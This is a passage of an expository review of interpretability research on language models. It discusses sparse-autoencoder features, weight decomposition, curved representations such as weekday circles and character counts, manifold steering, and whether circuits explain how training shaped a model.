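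They first trained SAEs on artificial data made by adding points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four directions were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where concepts such as years, colours and temperature trace out curved shapes, and moving an activation along the shape changes the model's output smoothly. For each shape, they added SAE features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAEs had captured the shapes, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of features matched the shape's dimension. On average it levelled off well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. For instance, most of the SAEs split the years between features for the decade and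 features for the final digit, which became active every ten years.

Researchers can try to regroup the pieces afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active overall. In Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The more obvious method, grouping features by the similarity of their directions, failed on three known shapes. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because many features belong to more than one shape, which blurs the groups.

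Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows how this affects an explanation. It describes a curve in a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing the curve took 23 SAE features, whose automatically generated labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", terms for statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles. None of the labels mentions rhyme, but 17 of the 23 concern words or fragments containing the letters "or". A careful reader could therefore guess that spelling was involved, though probably not that the features together track how words end when spoken. Goodfire chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such curves occur. The labels may also be partly at fault, because automatic naming of features has some of the same weaknesses as the naming of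 neurons.

### Whether dictionary features belong to the model

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) of at least 0.7 both times.

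SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their features. In Pythia 160M, a small open model, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had good descriptions. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE was unrelated to law.

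The amount of overlap between dictionaries depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries trained with the penalty had found over 90 per cent of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

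Bhalla and colleagues reply that we should expect disagreement if concepts lie on manifolds, because many sets of directions can cover the same shape equally well. This is true of the circle, where rotating the whole dictionary leaves the worst error unchanged. But a circle wouldn't produce the numbers Paulo and Belrose report. Shifting 12 evenly spaced directions by half a step moves each one 15 degrees, so its cosine similarity with its old position is 0.97, far above the threshold of 0.7. Explaining those numbers would require shapes that spread over more dimensions, or much less regular coverings, and evidence that the unshared features lie on such shapes.

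Another test is whether SAEs find readable features where there should be none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

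The control suggests that readable features can come from sparse structure already in the input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W, even a random one, gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), which is another sparse sum with the same coefficients. An SAE can recover those coefficients and find features that match words in the text, even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks can preserve this structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open whether preservation or strengthening explains their results.

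They also found a difference that was not reflected in the scores. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about the scores, and that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models. They also mention earlier work in which such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and their own scores showed a larger gap for the smallest Pythia model. Anyone citing a high average score as evidence of learned computation should still report the score for a random network alongside it.

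Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they trained the directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The third version still leaves considerable room for learning, because a unit-length direction can meet the 0.8 limit with a learned component of up to 0.6.

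Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew the true directions. They built activation vectors from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly those of the most common features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all the directions and the other three almost none. The data satisfied the strong form of the linear hypothesis by construction, so curved representations can't have caused these failures.

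### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs describe the vectors that pass between computations, but the computations themselves are in the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that they call subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, so that Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each subcomponent measures the input along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another, u. A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in many ways. The 2×2 identity matrix, for example, can be split along any pair of perpendicular axes. If every input lies along (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), a split along those two directions needs only one subcomponent for each input, while a split along the standard axes needs both.

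The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for economical ways to split a weight matrix into subcomponents. For each token, a second network predicts the importance of every subcomponent, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep importances low, discourage subcomponents that matter on many tokens, and keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix.

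Unimportant subcomponents must therefore be harmless in any combination, including when they are left on, which rules out the SAE's solution for the circle. Suppose the model copies a point on the circle, and 12 subcomponents each copy one direction at full strength, with only the nearest one marked important. Switching on that one alone works well for a point along its direction, but switching on all 12 multiplies the output by six, so training would eliminate this arrangement. Braun and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. The number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders (relatives of the SAE that predict a block's output from its input) used more features when given bigger dictionaries.

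VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 on average mattered at any one position. Many responded to recognisable categories such as punctuation or forms of the verb "to be". The method also works on attention layers, where subcomponents often span several heads. One pair of subcomponents in the second layer produces much of the attention to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution weakened that attention in every head where it was substantial.

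The decomposition also let researchers edit the model directly. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that they found a subcomponent that detects the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and rewrote its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as shocked faces. The edit had side effects similar to those of ordinary retraining, though retraining performed somewhat better.

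The decomposition is modestly accurate. Scaling each subcomponent by its predicted importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after only about 9 per cent of its training compute. The decomposition held up fairly well against 20 steps of the damaging optimisation but failed completely at 160. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, so it is unclear how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

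In one of their experiments, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents on their own raise this to 0.895, so they easily pass the usual test of sufficiency. They also form a neat explanation, in which one path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and another responds to "lost" by favouring object pronouns. But when the optimiser was free to switch the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly or fully back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443. The six do nothing to suppress the paths that favour other words, and Braun and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw.

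After the weights are split, the subcomponents still need to be grouped. Each one reads along a single direction, so a computation on a circle needs at least two, and we can't tell from any one of them alone that they belong together. Braun and colleagues provided a method for clustering subcomponents but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret them individually.

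## Curved representations and computation on them

Neither coordinate of a circle means much alone, so many researchers treat the whole circle as the unit of analysis. A representation manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies, such as the month of the year or the position in a line of text. A circle is intrinsically one-dimensional because a single angle specifies a point on it, but a flat space needs at least two dimensions to contain it.

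Research on these manifolds makes three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Shape:** the activations for different values of a concept lie along a particular curve. This needs measured activations, with enough values to show that the curve is more than a line drawn through a few points.
- **Decodability:** a person can read the concept's value off the activations. This needs a probe that works on new inputs.
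- **Use:** later layers compute with the curve. This needs interventions that move an activation along it, at the place where the computation happens, and change the output as predicted.

A probe could decode the day of the week from a network's activations even if the days don't form a circle, for example if the network stores them at seven random points. Even if the days do form a perfect circle, later layers might not use it.

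### Circles of days and months

Any feature that spans a plane can be written as two directions, so we need a criterion for when to treat the plane as a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that never occur together, like dog breeds. A unit circle meets neither condition. If the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two aren't independent, and both are nonzero at almost every point.

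Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping the directions in a sparse autoencoder by similarity, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and examining the principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The researchers then intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did calendar arithmetic, and concluded that the circles were the basic unit of computation in those tasks.

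The circles contradict only the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept that each circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a small flat subspace. They propose a version of superposition in which activations are sums of many low-dimensional features, some of them lines and others planes or larger subspaces.

### Counting characters on a rippled curve

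Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break in such text, a language model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, so "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't.

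The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early activations for each character count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A curve can allow such a good linear fit if it advances steadily in one direction while turning in others, as a helix does. The probe result alone therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

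Storing 150 counts along a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between using a straight line and giving each count its own dimension. On a straight line, neighbouring counts need a minimum gap to be distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and layer normalisation removes differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. Ripples in the curve improve the compromise by moving neighbouring counts further apart.

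To see why, join the two ends of the range for simplicity and place the 150 counts evenly around a circle of radius one. Neighbours are then 2.4 degrees apart, a distance of 0.042. Now use six coordinates instead of two:

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

Every vector still has length one, but neighbouring counts are now 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as on a plain circle. The drawback is that the dot product of two points no longer falls steadily to −1 as the angle θ between them grows to 180 degrees. It is now (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3, which falls from 1 to −0.44 at about 75 degrees, rises to zero at 120, and drops to −0.33 at 180. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, which they call ringing, in the similarities between the model's average activations. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted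 to its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, so ripples can arise simply from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions.

There is good evidence that the model uses the curve. Erasing the subspace that contains it greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break, and the researchers compared this with erasing a random subspace of the same size. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts also changed whether the model broke the line, and making the replacement only within the six dimensions was enough. Attention heads then compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve onto the other.

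Ten features from a learned dictionary, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstruct the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of one object. They found the features first, which required no prior idea of what to look for, and the curve then made the comparison with line width easier to understand. They warn that describing a manifold explicitly takes researchers a lot of time and may be hard for concepts less tidy than a count.

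### Adding months in base ten

A model that represents the months on a circle could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does this. They searched at the question's final token for small subspaces that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They tested these subspaces by patching. If a subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model output December.

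Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number to add worked with over 95 per cent accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer now worked. The block therefore combines the two inputs. But probes found no reliable circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25, although the circle was visible throughout at the word "August", where a researcher would naturally look for it.

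The model adds ordinary numbers instead of using the rotation. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both mean March, so the model had not yet reduced the total modulo 12. Even for month questions that the model answered wrongly, this method recovered the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

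Language models can represent numbers on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a circle for each decimal digit in two models and reported that intervening on these circles often changed the number as intended. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) described the causal evidence from that line of work as limited.

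Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. The sum is 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, or 4. But 14 is at the same point as 4 on that circle. With a period of 20, the angles are 144 and 108, which add up to 252 degrees, or 14. Small periods help with precision. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons responsible for period 2, the model gave more probability to the answers on either side of the correct one.

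They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the others in the block left it at 86 per cent. The neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster writes to the circle of one period. In this case, descriptions in terms of neurons and curves fit together, since we can use the circles to interpret the numbers in the stream and the neurons to identify which weights do the adding.

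The evidence that these particular circles carry the sum is less complete. To steer the answer by setting the angles directly, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges this and calls the account compelling but incomplete. The study also covers only one model and doesn't explain how that model converts a sum of 14 into February.

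Feucht and colleagues' result narrows the earlier claim about calendar circles but doesn't contradict the intervention results behind it. Changing the month represented at the word "August" should change the answer under either algorithm, since both use the starting month. So this intervention can show that the circle represents the month, but not that the model does its arithmetic by moving around the circle.

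### Steering along a curve

The usual way to steer a model is to add a vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the model represents a concept along a curve, this moves the activations off the curve. Goodfire demonstrated this with mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car sits in a valley between two hills. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current one and a push to the left or right. The network first encodes each frame as a vector of 64 numbers, and these vectors form a curve ordered by the car's position.

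The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the vectors. When they replaced the network's own encoding with successive points along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. Following a straight path between two encodings instead garbled the frames or made the car jump to another place. The curve folds back towards itself, so a straight path can cross empty space and then reach the encoding of a distant position.

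The accompanying paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), reports that distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances in the network's "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But for this experiment the researchers calculated behaviour from the encodings themselves, by measuring how close each one lay to the average encoding for every position. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how they calculated behaviour, so the predicted frames are better evidence.

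They ran the same comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, near the end of the model, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities to get a second curve, which represents the outputs the model produces without steering. Then they steered from one answer to another along the activation curve or along a straight line, and added up how far the outputs strayed from the second curve, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

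| Task | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far, because it cuts across the circle of days. If the circle has radius one, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, far from all seven days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that on such paths the model sometimes predicts tokens that aren't days.

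In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. Although the search optimised only the outputs, the paths it found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

The comparison is less relevant to steering in practice than the 2.8 suggests. Both paths start and finish at the same activations, so they differ only in between, and someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday could jump straight to the end. The curve helps when a user wants an intermediate value or doesn't know how far to push, but using it requires knowing the order of the values in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues note that in all their tasks the concept is the output, and that nobody has yet shown the same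 result for something like sycophancy, where there may be no tidy curve to follow.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days of the week consists mostly of interpolated points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days are meaningful representations in the model. They steered layer 2 activations in Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle and measured how strongly layer 28 responded to small changes at each point. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie where this sensitivity is low.

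Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and rose in between. Steering at a constant speed therefore changed the later activations in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days. The low-sensitivity regions also extended outwards from the circle like spokes. Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, produced a smoother change, so the two sets of results are compatible. Smooth outputs from steering near the end of the model don't show that earlier layers treat the day as a continuous quantity.

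Time of day is the most obvious thing the gaps between days could encode, and Engels and colleagues had reported that it shifts the representation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts for clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

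Uncertainty between two days did not produce activations in the gaps either, and in almost 50,000 excerpts of web text the activations formed seven clusters. Having a separate token for each day's name could alone produce some of this pattern. Blocking those tokens in the output weakened the pattern but didn't remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was most pronounced for movements along the circle and was less general than in the two newer models.

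For weekdays, the evidence supports seven points arranged in a circle better than it supports a continuous ring. This conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the character count, where the researchers measured 150 closely spaced values, or to the car, whose position is continuous.

### Regions in place of directions

The polytope lens, an older proposal by Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), treats regions of activation space as the basic units. In a ReLU network, each neuron divides the input space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons divide the space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Within each polytope, the set of active neurons is fixed, so the network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant.

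This exposes a weakness in treating directions as units. Take two neurons that compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). The input (1, 0.6) gives (1, 0). Doubling the input to (2, 1.2) switches on the second neuron and gives (2, 0.2), which points in a different direction. Under the linear hypothesis, doubling a vector should make the feature more intense without changing its meaning, but this holds reliably only within a region.

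The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Black and colleagues treat a group of neighbouring regions as a feature. Two adjacent regions differ in whether one neuron is on, so the network usually computes nearly the same function in both. When they clustered inputs to GPT-2 using only which neurons were on for each input, inputs with similar meanings still grouped together. But the directions they extracted from the same activations with a standard factorisation method also mostly had single meanings. The experiment therefore gave little reason to stop treating directions as features, and they concluded that both models they studied use directions to some extent.

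The polytope description is exact only for networks built from functions like ReLU. Llama's feed-forward blocks use a smooth function, so they have no sharp boundaries. The closest equivalent in such a model is perhaps the stable area around each weekday, and there are few enough of these areas to map, unlike polytopes.

### Structure that survives a change of coordinates

Neurons, directions and regions all depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. The essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* examines what would remain if explanations had to hold under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including ones that bend the space. Near a single point, only the rank of the layer's map remains, which is the number of independent directions that affect its output. For example, a layer might take in 512 numbers but use only a 22-number summary of them. Over larger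 distances, topological features such as loops also remain.

A continuous circle of months would still be a closed loop under such a change, but it could lose its roundness, even spacing and any ripples. Sparsity could also lose its meaning, because any layer is sparse in some choice of coordinates. The essay describes this as a serious loss and gives a rough guess that low-dimensional summaries account for a bit less than half of what interpretability needs. It suggests allowing fewer transformations, for example only those that aren't very sensitive to the exact weights.

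The character count shows that a coordinate-free theory, which allows any bending of the space, discards some of the geometry a network uses. The ripples in the count's representation are useful because they increase the distance between neighbouring counts relative to the noise, and because attention heads compare counts with dot products. Bending the space changes both the distances and the dot products. These changes matter because the network's weights multiply vectors in the coordinates it actually has.

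### Artefacts of the plot or the inputs

Sceptics can object that these shapes come from the method of plotting. In a toy calculation without a neural network, Gurnee and colleagues took 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest, and kept only the five dimensions that best preserved the similarities. The result was a rippled curve. Any ordered set of activations in which neighbours are similar could look like this in a principal component plot.

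One control is to measure similarities between the activation vectors directly, without choosing axes for a plot. The other is to intervene inside the low-dimensional space. Editing six dimensions was enough to move the line break, which should not have happened if the count occupied 150 dimensions and the plot had discarded most of them.

The shapes could also come from the inputs. Months that are close in the calendar appear in similar contexts, which can give their representations a circular arrangement even if no later computation uses it. Structure in the input can also pass through a network that has learned nothing, a concern raised by Heap and colleagues' work on random transformers. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy shows whether training contributed to the shape, but not whether the trained model uses it.

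Testing whether a model uses a curved representation requires intervening on it and comparing the effect with a fair control. The line-break study used a random subspace as its control, and Gupta and colleagues compared their weekday steering with a random direction of equal size. Transfer between tasks is even stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues fitted their number circles on addition problems alone, then used them to change the model's answers about months, so the circles can't simply reflect regularities in how people write about the calendar.

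Successful steering shows that later layers respond to changes in the planes containing the circles. Goodfire argues that it also proves the circles are real computational objects and not artefacts of visualisation. But the intervention used ten times the natural radius, so it doesn't show how much the circles contribute at their normal size. And the weekday results show that a model can respond to every point on a fitted curve while its own activations occupy only seven places along it.

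## What a circuit explains and what a question about training asks

Suppose researchers had traced every step by which Llama turns "six months after August" into "February", including the conversion from 14, which nobody has yet explained. They would know why the model gives that answer, but not why training led it to add ordinary numbers instead of moving round a circle of months. Biderman and colleagues separate "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior". They accept that answers to the first question are useful, for instance to a company that has to account for its product, but argue that a science of AI needs answers to the second. They think most mechanistic interpretability describes what a model computes but does not explain why the computation developed.

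A question about training always implies an alternative to how the model turned out. Asking why the model learned to add months, when it could have memorised the answers, is probably a question about the data and the loss. The choice of these 28 neurons to do the adding, rather than another 28, is probably a matter of the random initial weights. We can answer either question without answering the other.

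### The argument and its premises

The argument that a circuit cannot answer a question about training has four premises:

1. A circuit describes a finished model.
2. The same circuit is compatible with many training histories.
3. The same training recipe can produce different mechanisms.
4. To explain why training produced a mechanism, one has to say what would have formed with other data, another objective or another random seed.

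The first point is true almost by definition. Researchers can trace circuits at many checkpoints, but only the series of circuits describes the training history.

The two-weight model illustrates the second premise. Training on a single example, (1, 2) with target 3, moves its weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 1.1). A second copy starts from the same weights, trains on two examples, (1, 0) with target 0.8 and (0, 1) with target 1.1, and also ends at (0.8, 1.1). The finished models are identical, so every ablation has the same effect in both. But if both had started at (0, 0), the first would have ended at (0.6, 1.2) and the second still at (0.8, 1.1). The starting point therefore helps explain the first model's final weights but is irrelevant to the second's.

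This proves that a finished model's training history can't always be inferred from the model, though in practice the model often contains some evidence of it. For example, a circuit that closes quotation marks would be unlikely to form without quoted text in the training data. For large networks, it is therefore safer to weaken the premise and say that a circuit narrows down the possible histories, but rarely to one.

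The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite cases where runs that differ only in their random seed fall into clusters, each with its own way of generalising and its own internal mechanism, especially near the point where an ability first emerges. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found much the same algorithms across checkpoints and model sizes. The argument doesn't need the premise to hold everywhere. If every seed leads to the same mechanism, the seed doesn't help explain why that mechanism formed, but one can still ask what different data or a different objective would have produced.

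One objection to the fourth premise is that a complete record of a run, with every example and every update, already explains the final weights. For the two-weight model, such a record shows every step to (0.8, 1.1), but not whether the starting point made a difference. Finding that out requires changing the starting point and repeating the calculation.

The premise does need a statement of what may vary. Biderman and colleagues describe this problem in data attribution, which looks for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. The estimates can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence.

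### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose three signs that researchers are beginning to understand training. The first is the ability to predict a property of a model before its training run finishes, and ideally before it begins. The second is the ability to intervene when a run is heading toward an undesirable result. The third is the ability to design a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

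All three are easy for the two-weight model. The starting point and the training example are enough to predict the final weights. Adding the example (1, 0) with target 1 partway through redirects the weights to (1, 1). Starting at (0.5, 0) instead would lead to (1, 1) with the original example alone.

Prediction works well for the loss of large models, which developers can forecast from model size and computing budget. Some interventions have also succeeded. In one case that Biderman and colleagues cite, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop internal syntactic structure. By changing when this happened, they confirmed that it caused a later jump in grammatical ability. Design is much further behind. No known method, for example, makes an image generator depict women in each profession as often as labour statistics report, and training on images with those proportions is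 not enough.

Biderman and colleagues regard these abilities as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A curve fitted to past runs may predict a property even if nobody knows what drives it, and a search through enough training recipes may find one that works for unknown reasons. The abilities also apply to any kind of property, including some, such as a model's loss, that a laboratory can forecast without knowing any of the model's circuits. Forecasting which mechanism will form, however, requires a way to recognise that mechanism.

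### What circuits contribute

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the paper by Biderman and colleagues, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins, one doesn't understand "why anything works". Her essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, argues that it is difficult to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis unless we consider how a system develops. This goes too far as a claim about how a finished model computes. Researchers rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand, which showed that they had read the weights correctly without needing the training history.

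Circuits can also help answer questions about training, first by making those questions more specific. If all we know is that a model closes quotation marks correctly, we can only ask why it learned to. With the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, we can ask why the model computes the presence of a quotation and the type of mark as two separate values.

Researchers can also measure a known circuit during training. Course material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, lists questions about when the circuit forms, whether it forms suddenly or gradually, and which components appear first. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) similarly follows dictionary features across snapshots of a model and uses circuit tracing to connect them to the model's performance on tasks. Such work shows when changes happen and in what order. Two changes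 that occur together may have a common cause, so testing whether one produces the other requires an intervention, as in the case of syntactic structure.

Goodfire hopes to use interpretability for design as well, by shaping what a model learns from each training example. This is the company's stated aim and doesn't yet show that the method works.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

We can use a circuit to define what needs explaining only if there is a definite circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is one in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

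They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. More than one assignment can fit because XOR can be computed in different ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same output but have different intermediate steps. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations. Working in the opposite direction, they also chose two algorithms first and then looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total.

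Larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because even two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. The test is also lenient, since a circuit only has to give the right answers when everything else is removed. Many of the 85 would probably fail Braun and colleagues' test, in which an optimiser switches supposedly unimportant parts back on.

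Something similar happens in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Some of this effect is disruption, because activations copied from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer.

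*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that we should expect such alternatives and proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows far faster than the number of distinguishable outputs, so many circuits must give nearly the same result. Thirty connections, for example, already have over a billion subsets. But proving that such circuits exist doesn't show that the full model relies on them.

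Conversely, a single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that a circuit discovered on one variant often failed on the other.

All 85 XOR circuits belong to one network with one training history, so they can't show how training histories differ. The difficulty concerns explanation in general and affects questions about training indirectly, since we can't ask why training produced a mechanism until we can say which mechanism the model has. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. In such a model, several circuits could all be real, and we would ask why training produced the copies.

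### "It lowers the loss"

The fact that ablating a circuit raises the loss can explain why training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss, would produce some mechanism for the task. It doesn't explain why training produced that particular circuit, because other mechanisms might also reduce the loss, just as more than one pair of weights gives zero loss in the two-weight model. Using ablation of the finished model to explain the circuit's origin also assumes that what helps the model now is what helped when the circuit formed.

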